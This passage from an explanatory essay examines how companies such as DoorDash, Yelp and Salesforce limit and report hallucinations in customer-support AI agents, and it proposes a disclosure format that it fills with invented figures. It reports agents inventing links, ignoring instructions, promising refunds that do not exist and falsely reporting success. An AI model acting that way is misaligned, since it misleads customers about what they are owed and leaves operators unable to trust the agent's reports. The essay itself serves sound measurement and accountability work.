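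If DoorDash did see a 90% fall in flagged live conversations, its judge must raise very few false alarms, and the fall would be good evidence for both the judge and the new design. DoorDash's post gives neither the live counts nor the judge's accuracy. Readers have reason to want both figures, because Advani found that judge models are poor at spotting false reports of success.

### Fixed text and scripted steps at Yelp and Salesforce

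Other companies have limited what the model is allowed to do. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes an agent that sorts each request into one of five types. General questions go to a model that answers from about 370 help articles. Requests about cancellations and reviews get fixed text, because Yelp considers the financial and legal risk too high. The agent guides customers who want refunds to a form.

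Yelp's model frequently invented web links, so a program now checks that every link in a reply comes from one of the retrieved articles. This check is much more definite than DoorDash's similarity score, since a link either appears in an article or doesn't, but it covers only links. In Yelp's tests, the search placed the right articles among its top five results about 94% of the time. When the search misses, the model has to detect that the retrieved articles don't contain the answer. Yelp reports that the new agent resolved twice as many contacts as the old one in a live comparison, but gives no rate of false statements.

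Salesforce has moved in the same direction. It sells Agentforce, software that other companies use to build customer service agents. Late in 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Parulekar blames the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when customers asked about something else.

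Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, disputed the "lost trust" reading in an interview for Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*. He said the company had always held that a language model alone was not enough, and had learned from customers that models follow long procedures inconsistently. The two accounts differ mostly in tone. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) also describes a design in which the model interprets the request and fixed logic carries out critical actions.

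Designers write that logic in a language called Agent Script, which gives Agentforce something like a flow controller. Thattai told TechTarget that agents become less reliable as their instructions get more complicated, which fits the results of Balaji and colleagues. A script can make sure a refund follows the rules, but if the model writes the message to the customer, the message may still contain the wrong amount.

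Salesforce's figures are of little use as measurements, because none comes with a definition or a sample and none is a rate of hallucination. The company writes that agents follow detailed prompt instructions 95% of the time and that a 5% failure rate on something like returns would be unacceptable to most companies. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, has claimed 93% accuracy for its agents, and Thattai has said that 90% consistency is not good enough for banks or hospitals. The 95% figure also appears in an argument for buying the scripting language.

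| Company report | Reported result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 90% fewer hallucinations | Replies unrelated or only partly related to the help articles | Starting rate, sample, judges, share of replies blocked |
| Warne and colleagues | 90% fewer in simulation, with a similar result in live service | Unsupported facts and capabilities, possibly also policy breaches | Starting rate, live counts, accuracy of the judge |
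| Yelp | Twice the resolution rate | Contacts resolved by the agent | Any rate of false statements |
| Salesforce | Instructions followed 95% of the time | Compliance with a prompt | Definition, sample, any rate of false statements |

### Why the public cases and the company figures seem to conflict

News coverage alone gives the impression that support agents make things up all the time, while company reports make the problem look nearly solved. Both impressions could arise at almost any true rate of hallucination.

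A failure becomes public only if the customer learns the statement was false, has kept a copy and can get someone to listen. Moffatt had a screenshot and took the airline to a tribunal over C$880. Giacomelli went to a national broadcaster. Bennett has more than 140,000 YouTube followers, and Cursor's customers are programmers who use Hacker News. Most people who get a wrong answer about a delivery have none of these advantages.

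Errors in the customer's favour are probably also easier to discover. Moffatt and Giacomelli learned that the chatbot was wrong when staff refused to honour what it had promised. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a ticket can't be refunded, the customer may give up, and no employee ever has to correct the error.

Collections of incidents don't show how often support agents fail. The AI Incident Database (2026) gathers reports of harm from AI systems, and its review of February to April 2026 groups customer support failures with self-harm and emotional dependence on chatbots. That category has nine entries, although DoorDash's courier agent alone was helping thousands of people a day in 2024.

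Companies, by contrast, hold the full set of conversations, but they choose how to define hallucination, which conversations to sample and when to publish. They also have little reason to publish a result that makes them look bad. A reported 90% reduction may be real, but it doesn't measure the risk to the next customer.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A useful report would let an outsider work out how often customers hear something false and in which kinds of request. It could be short. Here is an example with invented figures:

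| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Any statement or tool call that the conversation, tool results, policy document or help articles contradict or do not support |
| Sample | 2,000 conversations, drawn at random from all 400,000 in March, including those marked as resolved |
| Judges | Two trained readers with access to the tool log, and a third for disagreements |
| Result | 14 conversations with at least one hallucination, or 0.7% (95% confidence interval: 0.4% to 1.2%) |
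| By type of request | 5 of 1,700 routine questions (0.3%), 9 of 300 refund disputes (3%) |
| Coverage | The agent handed 6% of all conversations to staff |
| Version | The model, prompt and policy document in use that month |

Even a rate of 0.7% implies about 2,800 conversations with a hallucination in one month, and a newspaper might hear of only one of them. The breakdown shows that the hallucinations are concentrated in refund disputes, where the operator could use fixed text or require approval. Without the coverage figure, a company could lower its rate by sending difficult customers to staff. The sample has to include resolved conversations because a customer who believes a false report of a refund will seem satisfied.

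A separate count of selection errors would also be worth having, since a rate like Baidu's 0% leaves them out.

All of this can be done with existing technology. Reading 2,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 100 hours per reader. DoorDash already has people read random transcripts, and *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) reports that for a long time the company tested changes on as little as 1% of users and reviewed the transcripts by hand. A judge model could extend the sample if the company also published how often the judge misses hallucinations and raises false alarms.

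Insurers have a direct interest in such figures. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London began offering cover in May 2025 for losses from underperforming AI products, including claims by customers. Regulators may ask for different figures. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, New York City has proposed rules that would make businesses count automated conversations that ended without a transfer to a person, and customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. A customer who has been promised a refund that doesn't exist would add to the first count, but the second could miss them because they may well wait longer than 72 hours before asking about the money.
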